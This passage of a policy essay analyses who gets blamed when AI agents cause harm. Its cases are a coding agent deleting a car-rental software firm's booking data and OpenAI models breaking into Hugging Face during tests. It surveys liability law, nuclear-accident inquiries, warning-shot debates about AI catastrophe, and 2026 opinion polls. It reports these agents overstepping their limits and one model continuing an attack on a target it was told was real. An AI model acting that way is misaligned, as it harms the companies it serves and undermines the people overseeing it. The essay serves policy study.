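AB 316 does not make anyone automatically liable. If a car-rental firm sued PocketOS in California over its lost bookings, PocketOS could not escape liability by arguing that Claude had acted on its own. But it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that Railway or Anysphere was partly at fault, and the rental firm would still have to prove the rest of its case. A company could therefore still call its agent rogue to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, which is the defence that Nguyen and colleagues worry about.

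The law also leaves a gap in criminal cases. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who access a computer intentionally. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are therefore poorly equipped to deal with agents, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, warned in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

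Intent is a problem for the tool comparison. If an agent is only a tool, any intention to break into a computer must belong to a person, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended to break into Hugging Face. Someone who accepts Ferguson's view of agents and wants OpenAI to answer for hacking therefore has a reason to change the law. The gap does not affect every kind of case, because negligence and consumer protection law generally do not require proof that a company meant to do harm.

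The Trump administration has so far preferred lawsuits under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety was for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". But Stanciuc notes that it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it would have to pay. One draft bill in Congress would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

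### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to the companies that make AI and the organisations that use it. Under the Act, a company is a "provider" if it develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under its own name. The strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or credit scoring.

The table applies these roles to the companies in the PocketOS case, as if it had happened in the EU and Cursor counted as a high-risk system. In July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

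| Role | Company | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Anthropic | Document the model for companies that build on it. For the most capable models, also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Anysphere | Manage risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in some regulated products |
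| Deployer of a high-risk system | PocketOS | Follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the right training and authority | Same as for the system's provider |

The EU has therefore imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models well before its main duties for deployers. A coding agent at a car-rental software firm would probably not count as high-risk, so a European company like PocketOS would not have those deployer duties even after 2027.

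Hennis explains that a deployer can also take on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. This makes it harder for a company to avoid responsibility by calling itself a mere user of someone else's AI.

The EU AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI did have to report the Hugging Face intrusion under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

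### Small deployers and the moral crumple zone

Blaming the deployer may be unfair when it can control an agent's permissions but can't examine how the developer trained the agent. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a similar problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame and protect the technology, despite having had little control over it.

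One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious mistakes, but years of automation had also left them with little practice at this kind of flying. Blaming only the pilots would leave out the system that had put them in that position.

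Elish was writing about individual operators, who have less choice than a company does. PocketOS decided to use an AI agent, benefited from it, and could have kept its backups elsewhere. But a small firm can't inspect a model's training, and it may have little power to negotiate with its suppliers. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. In the PocketOS case, those people worked for several companies.

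Tech Policy Press' *Where Is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* warns of a related mistake: holding people accountable for visible results while overlooking earlier design decisions. Singh's talk *The Oversight Fallacy* proposes building oversight into agents and supporting it with training, audit rights and clear authority to stop an agent's work, so that the burden does not fall on individual users.

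Blaming only deployers can also make accidents more likely. Suppose 1,000 small firms use the same agent, and a flaw in it gives each firm a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of an accident that costs $500,000. The expected loss is $500 a year per firm, or $500,000 in total. The developer could remove the flaw for $200,000 a year, or each firm could protect itself for $600 a year, which is $600,000 in total. If the firms bear all the losses, the developer has little financial reason to remove the flaw, and each firm would spend more on protection than it expects to lose.

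If only the firms are liable, none of them has a financial reason to spend $600 to avoid an average loss of $500. The developer has no legal reason to spend anything, so the accidents continue even though removing the flaw would cost less than half as much as the damage. If the developer is liable for half of the losses, it can expect to pay $250,000 a year, and removing the flaw becomes cheaper. The firms could also pressure the developer by refusing to buy the agent, but only if they knew about the flaw.

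The answer changes if each firm could prevent the accident for $50 a year by requiring a person to approve deletions. The total cost would then be only $50,000 a year, and it would make sense for the law to push firms to require approval. Blaming the deployer is therefore most useful when the deployer could have prevented the harm easily and had enough information to know that it should.

Courts can hold more than one company responsible for the same harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If several companies are liable for the same damage, a victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide the cost. A manufacturer owes the victim no less because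 someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so a deployer's carelessness would not excuse the maker of a defective AI system.

The directive would not have helped PocketOS, however. It compensates individuals for injuries, damaged property and lost personal data, but, as Hennis points out, it excludes data that people use for work. A small firm that lost its business records would have to rely on its contracts and national law.

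## When an AI failure works as a warning shot

An AI failure works as a warning shot when a limited harm or near miss leads people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. Because this definition depends on how people respond, nobody can tell on the day of an incident whether it was a warning shot. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved alarmingly in 2023, the writer Gwern Branwen called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation" in a comment reproduced under Holly Elmore's essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a minor, easily patched bug to another. Blaming the deployer makes it easier to see the failure as a minor bug, because the patch can be as simple as a change of settings.

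A near miss is a failure that could have done serious harm but did not. An ordinary accident does harm, but people accept it as a known consequence of some activity, as they do with most car crashes. The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws attention to a problem. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) explains that Thomas Birkland later narrowed the term. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests future harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland added "potential" because many disasters lead to little change, and nobody can know beforehand which ones will lead to more.

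A focusing event can attract attention without working as a warning shot. School shootings in the United States get a lot of attention but seldom change policy, partly because rival groups flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a focusing event. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes COVID-19 as a prime example, while DeLeo and colleagues think it developed too slowly and spread too widely to fit Birkland's definition, even though it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the media.

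In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after such an event. Blaming the deployer can serve either purpose. A company can contain the issue by saying that one engineer had the wrong permissions, while campaigners can expand it by saying that companies everywhere give their AI agents too much access.

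### Signal value

How much an accident alarms people depends on more than the number of deaths. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1987 that a train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. In slides on risk perception, Slovic calls this quality signal value. It is high when people think an accident provides new information about the likelihood of similar or more destructive accidents.

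Blaming the deployer could lower the signal value of an AI failure by making the cause sound familiar. If an agent searched for a key and deleted a company's data, other agents might do the same. But if people blame the company for keeping its backups in the wrong place, the failure sounds like ordinary carelessness, which they already expect from some firms.

But people can also learn about AI risk from a deployer's mistake. Readers may assume that larger firms are more careful than PocketOS, but they can less easily assume that other deployers are more expert than OpenAI, which had trained the models it failed to supervise. OpenAI's failure therefore gives people some reason to expect worse supervision elsewhere.

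Slovic's examples of high-signal accidents are the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Bad management contributed to all three, so an accident can remain alarming even when people know that managers were at fault. But all three killed people, and a lost booking database may be easier to explain away.

### Conditions for a successful warning shot

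Researchers who want to halt the development of more capable AI have proposed conditions that a warning shot would have to meet. The right-hand column below adds the likely effect of blaming the deployer. This is an inference from the evidence on blame, as no one has measured the effect.

| Condition | Likely effect of blaming the deployer |
|---|---|
| The event happens, and early enough for people to act | None on the event, though a dispute over blame can use up time |
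| People feel its effects vividly | Little |
| It happens suddenly | Little |
| It surprises people | Less surprise if the mistake sounds familiar, more if the deployer had a good reputation |
| People attribute it to AI | Weaker if the mistake becomes the whole story |
| It turns people against further AI development | Weaker, because some of the anger goes to the deployer |
| Supporters have a workable policy ready | Helps rules on deployment more than rules on models |

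Two cyberattacks illustrate the second condition. In 2015 hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession took lasting notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol across the south-east. The Colonial attack was less sophisticated than the one in Ukraine, but far more Americans felt its effects.

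Colonial Pipeline had also made a simple mistake. The attackers got in through an old account that needed only a password. The government still responded, and it aimed its response at operators. Within three months, the US Transportation Security Administration had issued two sets of mandatory security rules for pipelines.

Blaming the deployer has a less predictable effect on whether people connect a failure with AI at all. Saying "the company let its AI agent run loose" identifies the AI as part of the failure, while calling it a "misconfiguration" can leave the AI out. A similar problem could arise if police used an armed robot against a crowd. The footage would be shocking, but people might be angry at the police department and the robot's manufacturer rather than the companies that developed the AI.

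The sixth condition, which concerns hostility to AI development, shows that the researchers want a warning shot to lead to restraints on building more capable AI. If an incident led only to new rules on permissions and logging, they would consider it a failed warning shot, even if those rules prevented many accidents. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from careless use could call the same outcome a success. The disagreement over deployer attribution is therefore partly about which larger danger an incident should warn people of.

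### Whether people would respond

People who hope that warning shots will bring action assume that an event can persuade those whom arguments have not. Many Americans had vaguely heard of Soviet advances in rockets and bombs before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. Within a year of the launch, Congress had passed a law that put large sums into science education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. But the United States responded by trying to outpace the Soviet Union. A government alarmed by an AI failure might likewise decide to build better AI faster, particularly if it thinks a rival will.

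The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska is a closer parallel, because much of the public anger fell on the ship's captain, who had been drinking. According to DeLeo and colleagues, the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The Act made it easier to check mariners for drug and alcohol problems, but it also required new oil tankers to have double hulls. Blaming the captain evidently did not stop Congress from regulating ship design. It helped that people had been proposing double hulls since the 1970s, so a design rule was available when the spill happened.

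Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a disaster would work as a warning shot only for people who already know what it would mean. They need to recognise the event quickly as evidence that AI is dangerous and see from it what to do next.

In the essay's hypothetical scenario, an AI that runs intensive-care machines kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would reduce costs and suffering. The news emerges one hospital at a time. One hospital reports a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, many people have accepted a different explanation or lost interest.

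In this scenario, blaming the deployer does harm because it is the first explanation to emerge. Hospitals know about their own power supplies and updates long before anyone has examined the model. The scenario is invented, however, and Elmore's main real example is personal. Elmore left another career because ChatGPT contradicted firm expectations about what computers could do. This shows how preparation can work for one person, but someone with such detailed expectations was already unusually familiar with the subject. Preparation could also lead people to blame the company, because those who have heard for years that companies misuse technology are ready to recognise a careless deployer.

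Soares (2022) is more pessimistic about governments. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, he treats the COVID-19 pandemic as a practice run for AI. The pandemic killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Soares thinks a ban should have been far easier than restraining AI, because only a few researchers wanted to continue the work, while AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

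Some readers replied that the pandemic is only one case. One pointed out that governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they addressed the Y2K computer bug and tracked asteroids without waiting for a disaster. A British reader had found it easy to influence pandemic policy. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares who defended his view, answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so past successes offer limited reassurance.

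The pandemic is also a poor test of how governments respond to a clear warning, because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. Even among people who believe it did, some blame poor safety procedures at one laboratory and may want better procedures, while others blame the practice of making viruses more dangerous and may want to ban it. After an AI failure, people can be divided in the same way over whether to oversee how models are deployed or the models themselves.

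Worse, a catastrophe may come without any useful warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any disaster that people survive would therefore probably come from a much weaker system, and the public might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could say the terrorist was the real problem and ask to build more capable AI for defence.

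This argument depends on how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. If weak and strong systems share the same bad tendencies, a weak system's failure can still be informative. The UK AI Security Institute's replay of the Mythos 5 attack provided such evidence, because the model continued when told that its target was a real outsider. The supplement replies that such behaviour may never look alarming enough while it remains harmless. It accepts that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if politicians who already wanted a ban used the disaster to justify it, much as American officials used the September 11 attacks to justify invading Iraq.

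If Anyone Builds It also contrasts AI with aviation, where investigators can usually trace a crash to particular parts and decisions. When a model misbehaves, its developer often retrains it without finding out exactly what went wrong inside. This gives investigators a reason to favour explanations that blame the deployer, even when nobody intends to protect the developer. They can find an open internet connection in a configuration file, but they have no comparable way to find out why a model acted recklessly.

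### International agreements after four crises

A warning about AI may need to prompt several governments to act at the same time, because companies in one country can harm people in others. Four well-documented crises suggest when warnings have this effect.

| Crisis | International result | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No new treaty | The harm stayed within the United States |
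| Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | The Montreal Protocol, 1987 | A UN body had prepared the talks, and industry had substitutes for the harmful chemicals |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two treaties within five months | Fallout crossed borders, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could draft treaties quickly |
| COVID-19, from 2020 | Revised health regulations, 2024, and a pandemic agreement, 2025 | Countries disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines |

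Three of the four crises led to binding agreements, but this doesn't show how often warning shots succeed, because people remember crises that had large consequences. Among other crises, the 2014 Ebola epidemic led to calls for better coordination but no new treaty. Governments responded to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident with a non-binding plan, although it received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. Even the pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate, has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

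In each successful case, it helped that an international body already existed, that the harm crossed borders, and that someone had a solution ready. A clear cause also helped after Chernobyl, but it was not essential, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole.

Blaming deployers could make an international response to AI less likely. Three Mile Island seemed to reveal faults in American regulation, which Americans could correct by themselves. A country can likewise discipline a careless company without a treaty. A flaw in a model that companies use worldwide would give other governments a more direct stake in the response.

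### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to reduce pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, which the operators took to mean that it had closed. Other instruments suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, although very little radiation escaped.

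Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, blamed the operators, much as an AI developer might blame a deployer's staff. *The Inconvenient Public*, a chapter on product liability, calls this reaction natural because producers see clearly in hindsight what the user should have done and remember how carefully they designed the product. Accidents then continue while each side blames the other.

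President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In its October 1979 report, the commission accepted that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it attributed those actions partly to poor training and confusing procedures. More than 100 alarms had sounded in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators there had made the same mistake. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer had warned colleagues about it, but the company had not given its customers clear instructions.

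The commission thought the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures, including failures by the manufacturer, the plant's owner and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Although the commission attributed the accident mostly to how people ran the technology, extensive reform followed. The NRC paused new operating licences and tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency planning. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared their performance. After Chernobyl, the institute became the model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators.

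Blaming people therefore did not prevent reform in this case, but it may have mattered that the inquiry spread the blame widely. If it had blamed only the operators on duty, it would have had little reason to criticise the NRC. There is no way to know whether a narrower report would have led to weaker rules.

The effect on public concern is even harder to isolate. Around 140,000 people left the area within days, months before the Kemeny report, while officials were contradicting one another. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened 12 days before the accident. Lasting fear may not explain why the NRC did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012, because power companies had begun cancelling orders before the accident, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

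### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps during a blackout. They ran the reactor at very low power, with several safety systems switched off and most of the control rods withdrawn. Power surged, and explosions destroyed the reactor. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish plant detected radiation two days later.

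In August, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules. The agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) relied on that account for its first report, INSAG-1, which mentioned weaknesses in the reactor but mainly blamed human error and rule-breaking. In 1987 a Soviet court sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in a labour camp.

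The group revised its view in 1992, after Soviet investigators released more information. Its revised report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to two features of the reactor's design. At low power, the reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections that could briefly increase the reaction as the rods entered the core, so pressing the emergency shutdown button could make a surge worse. Engineers had noticed this effect at a plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it, and Chernobyl's operating instructions did not cover it. INSAG also found that some of the supposed violations had not broken any rule. It still criticised the operators and described a poor safety culture throughout the Soviet nuclear industry.

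Much of the response came while the official explanation still blamed the operators. Governments adopted the two IAEA treaties in September 1986, the same month INSAG-1 appeared, and Italians voted against nuclear power in referendums in November 1987. Blaming the operators did not reassure people who had fallout on their fields. However, the treaties dealt with warning other countries and helping them after an accident, and set no standards for reactor design.

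Soviet officials in Vienna blamed the Chernobyl operators, but they also described plans to modify the other reactors of the same type, and engineers later altered the control rods and the fuel. The public explanation for a failure can be a poor guide to what experts repair. An AI developer could likewise blame a customer in public while retraining the model. That would reduce the danger, but outsiders would have less reason to ask whether the retraining had worked or whether other models needed it.

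Blaming the reactor's design for the Chernobyl accident could also reassure people. Western officials stressed that their own reactors had a different design and stood inside strong containment buildings. Much of this was true, and it let them treat the accident as a Soviet problem. An AI developer could use model attribution in the same way, by saying that only a competitor's model behaves so badly.

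We can't tell from Chernobyl what would have happened if the world had heard in 1986 that the reactor's design helped cause the accident. By 1992 the Soviet Union had collapsed, and many countries had already decided what to do about nuclear power. Earlier disclosure might have led those countries to demand faster changes to the 15 or so similar reactors still running, or it might have made Western governments even more confident in their own reactors.

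## What happened to opinion and policy after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and its August report described the warnings its staff had missed. American polls in September and October still found widespread fear of AI, distrust of the people who run AI companies, and strong support for safety rules. We would expect less concern if blaming the deployer reassured people about AI. But many Americans already had these fears and opinions before July, so it is hard to tell how much the incidents affected the poll results.

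### Fear of AI in the autumn polls

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults on 24–27 September, and the margin of error was 3.5 percentage points.

Other pollsters found very different levels of fear, largely because they asked different questions. In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate several risks in a poll published on 21 October (ABC News, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). The online magazine The Argument had polled 3,008 registered voters between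 29 May and 3 June (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Poll in 2026 | Answer about human survival | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico, September | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds |
| Politico, September | Almost certain that AI could do so | 17% |
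| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned about a threat to survival | 73% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October | High risk of extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned about it without calling it likely or a high risk. The difference between 27% in early June and 73% in late September is therefore almost no evidence of whether fear grew over the summer.

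Question wording also affected support for policy. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause in development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

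In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, which is close to what had happened at Hugging Face. This was the most common fear, ahead of AI eliminating many jobs, which 65% saw as a high risk. But "AI hacking" can mean either a criminal using a model or a model acting without orders, so the poll didn't measure which explanation of the July intrusion people had accepted.

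### Comparisons with earlier polls

Repeated questions are a much better guide to change. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives, and twice whether people would oppose an AI data centre in their community. The March figures below come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March. The September data-centre figure comes from Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

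| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion on harm or good | 18% | 11% | 13% |
| Oppose a local data centre | Not available | 65% | 72% |

Pessimism about daily life rose by 11 points in the year before March, then fell by 2 points by September. The March and September surveys had margins of error of 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the difference between them is about 4.8 points (the square root of 3.3² + 3.5²). The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 7-point fall to a 3-point rise. A large increase in pessimism after the incidents is unlikely, at least on this question.

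However, the question may be a poor measure of what people learned from the incidents. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might find it as useful as before and still be alarmed that an AI agent had broken into a company. Quinnipiac's question on human survival would be a better test, but its March release reported no earlier result for it. In that release, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in general. The lower figure of 73% in September is not evidence that concern fell, because the September question was about a much more specific danger.

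The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a panel of American adults who answered the same questions in February–March and again between 16 June and 19 July. Opposition to local data centres rose by 7 points between the two rounds, which is more than sampling error would easily explain. But it had been rising before anyone knew about the intrusion, and the second round ended two days before OpenAI admitted its part.

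| Annenberg panel | February–March 2026 | June–July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% | 61% | +12 points |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% | 68% | +3 points |
| Expect AI to have a negative effect on the United States | 42% | 39% | −2 points |

Only the change on data centres was statistically significant, and electricity prices probably contributed more to it than rogue agents did. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 72% of those who opposed a local data centre cited electricity costs as a reason, and 64% cited water use. A researcher with only Quinnipiac's March and September figures could easily have attributed the rise to the incidents, although it was well under way by mid-July.

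The PocketOS deletion also happened between Annenberg's two rounds. It did not visibly change Americans' general view of AI, but most of them probably never heard about a data loss at a small software company.

Demand for regulation was high long before July. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 74% thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

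Polls about the pace of AI give similar results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a poll of 2,140 adults by The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) had already reported a majority for that view in February, as had a May poll by YouGov (2026) for The Economist.

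| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not reported |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures look almost identical, but 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Excluding them, 75% said "too quickly", which would make the September figure look like a decline. The pollsters also used different panels. These results can show that most Americans already wanted AI to develop more slowly before the incidents, but not whether that share rose or fell by a few points.

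### Party differences

National averages can also hide changes that differ by party. In the May YouGov poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of 9 points. In YouGov's poll of 29 May–1 June, which used a similar question, the figures were 71% and 66%. In the September AP-NORC poll, they were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points.

Differences between the polls may explain some of this, but a political explanation is also plausible. President Trump opposed slowing down, mainly because he feared China would gain an advantage, and he called warnings about AI a "hoax". Republicans may have become less worried because they trust him, regardless of what they thought had gone wrong at OpenAI.

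Liberals and conservatives have diverged over a longer period in their concern about human extinction from AI. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) surveyed 20,810 American adults and found that 46% were concerned that AI might bring about "the end of the human race". YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. Those figures span three years, so the July incidents can account for at most part of the change.

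YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found the same divide in a poll of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that most people in both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults called this extremely or very important.

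### Fear of agents and distrust of companies

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent worried more about humans using AI, and 33% about autonomous agents. This doesn't show that most people accept the deployer explanation, because neither answer describes a careless deployer. A human who uses AI "to do harm to humanity" sounds like a terrorist or a criminal. OpenAI's staff had not meant to harm anyone, and a respondent who blamed them for poor supervision could have picked either answer.

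The question also asked people to compare two fears, so choosing one does not mean dismissing the other. In the same sample, 73% were concerned about the threat future AI systems pose to human survival. At least 25% of respondents (52% + 73% − 100%) must therefore have shared that concern while being more worried about human misuse.

About 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so by the same arithmetic, at least 47% both distrusted those leaders and were concerned about survival. Blaming a company therefore need not remove fear of the technology, unless blame works very differently from distrust. People can distrust an executive for many reasons, including that they think the executive is building something dangerous.

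YouGov's British poll in August measured blame more directly. It found that 56% held the company most responsible for break-ins during AI tests and 61% wanted stricter regulation of such testing. Between 17% and 56% of respondents must have given both answers, so some people who blamed the company also wanted stricter rules. The published totals don't show whether people who blamed the company were more or less likely than others to want those rules.

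Support for such rules was even stronger among Americans. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies that develop AI to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Because this requirement applies to developers, it is closer to model oversight than to rules for a firm like PocketOS. At least 38% of respondents must have both supported it and worried more about human misuse than about autonomous agents.

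Distrust of the industry had also been growing before July. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). OpenAI's failures could have confirmed a suspicion many people already held.

### Investigations, commitments and calls to slow down

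Officials responded partly by investigating. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry, the Senate began an investigation and held a hearing, and several state attorneys general started to examine OpenAI's decisions. The table classifies these and other responses by the explanation their sponsors emphasised and the kind of oversight they involve. The categories are approximate, since investigators examining how OpenAI ran its tests could also find problems in how it trained its models.

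| Response | Explanation emphasised | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| State attorneys general | The company's decisions | Mostly deployment, under existing law |
| FTC inquiry | A company answers for what its agents do | Mostly deployment, under existing law |
| White House commitments | No single explanation | Both kinds, but voluntary |
| Appeals to pace AI development | Increasingly powerful models | Mostly model oversight |

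The Senate hearing does not fit neatly into any of these rows. The gap in hacking law that Paul Ohm described to senators exists whether investigators blame the model or the company. The draft bill that would hold even careful developers liable is also hard to classify. It would give developers a financial reason to improve their tests and safeguards without requiring any particular one.

On 29 September, after a lunch at the White House, Trump announced that AI industry leaders had agreed to regulate themselves. Claims Journal reports that they accepted voluntary measures in place of new federal rules. These included outside safety assessments of models, which are a form of model oversight, and stricter internal controls over the companies' systems, which are closer to deployment oversight. Trump described the agreement as a "constitution" and later announced a task force called the Super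 Intelligence Force.

The agreement came a day after AP-NORC finished interviewing and two days after Quinnipiac did, so neither poll measured how the public received it. But the agreement shows how far policy can depart from opinion, since the President chose voluntary commitments in the same week that 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they would support a requirement. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of how he was handling AI, but 39% trusted neither party to do a good job with it, so voters who wanted stricter rules had no obvious party to support.

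Some of the strongest demands for model oversight came from inside the industry. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Work on the letter probably began before the disclosure, since collecting so many signatures takes time.

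In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the appeal. Claims Journal attributes Amodei's decision partly to fears raised by the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents. Amodei added detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and government power to block risky training. It also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

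Axios' *AI leaders beg*, from December 2026, reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. Much of the public seems to take the industry's warnings more seriously. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt. But people who believe AI is dangerous because its makers admit it can still distrust those makers for continuing to build it.

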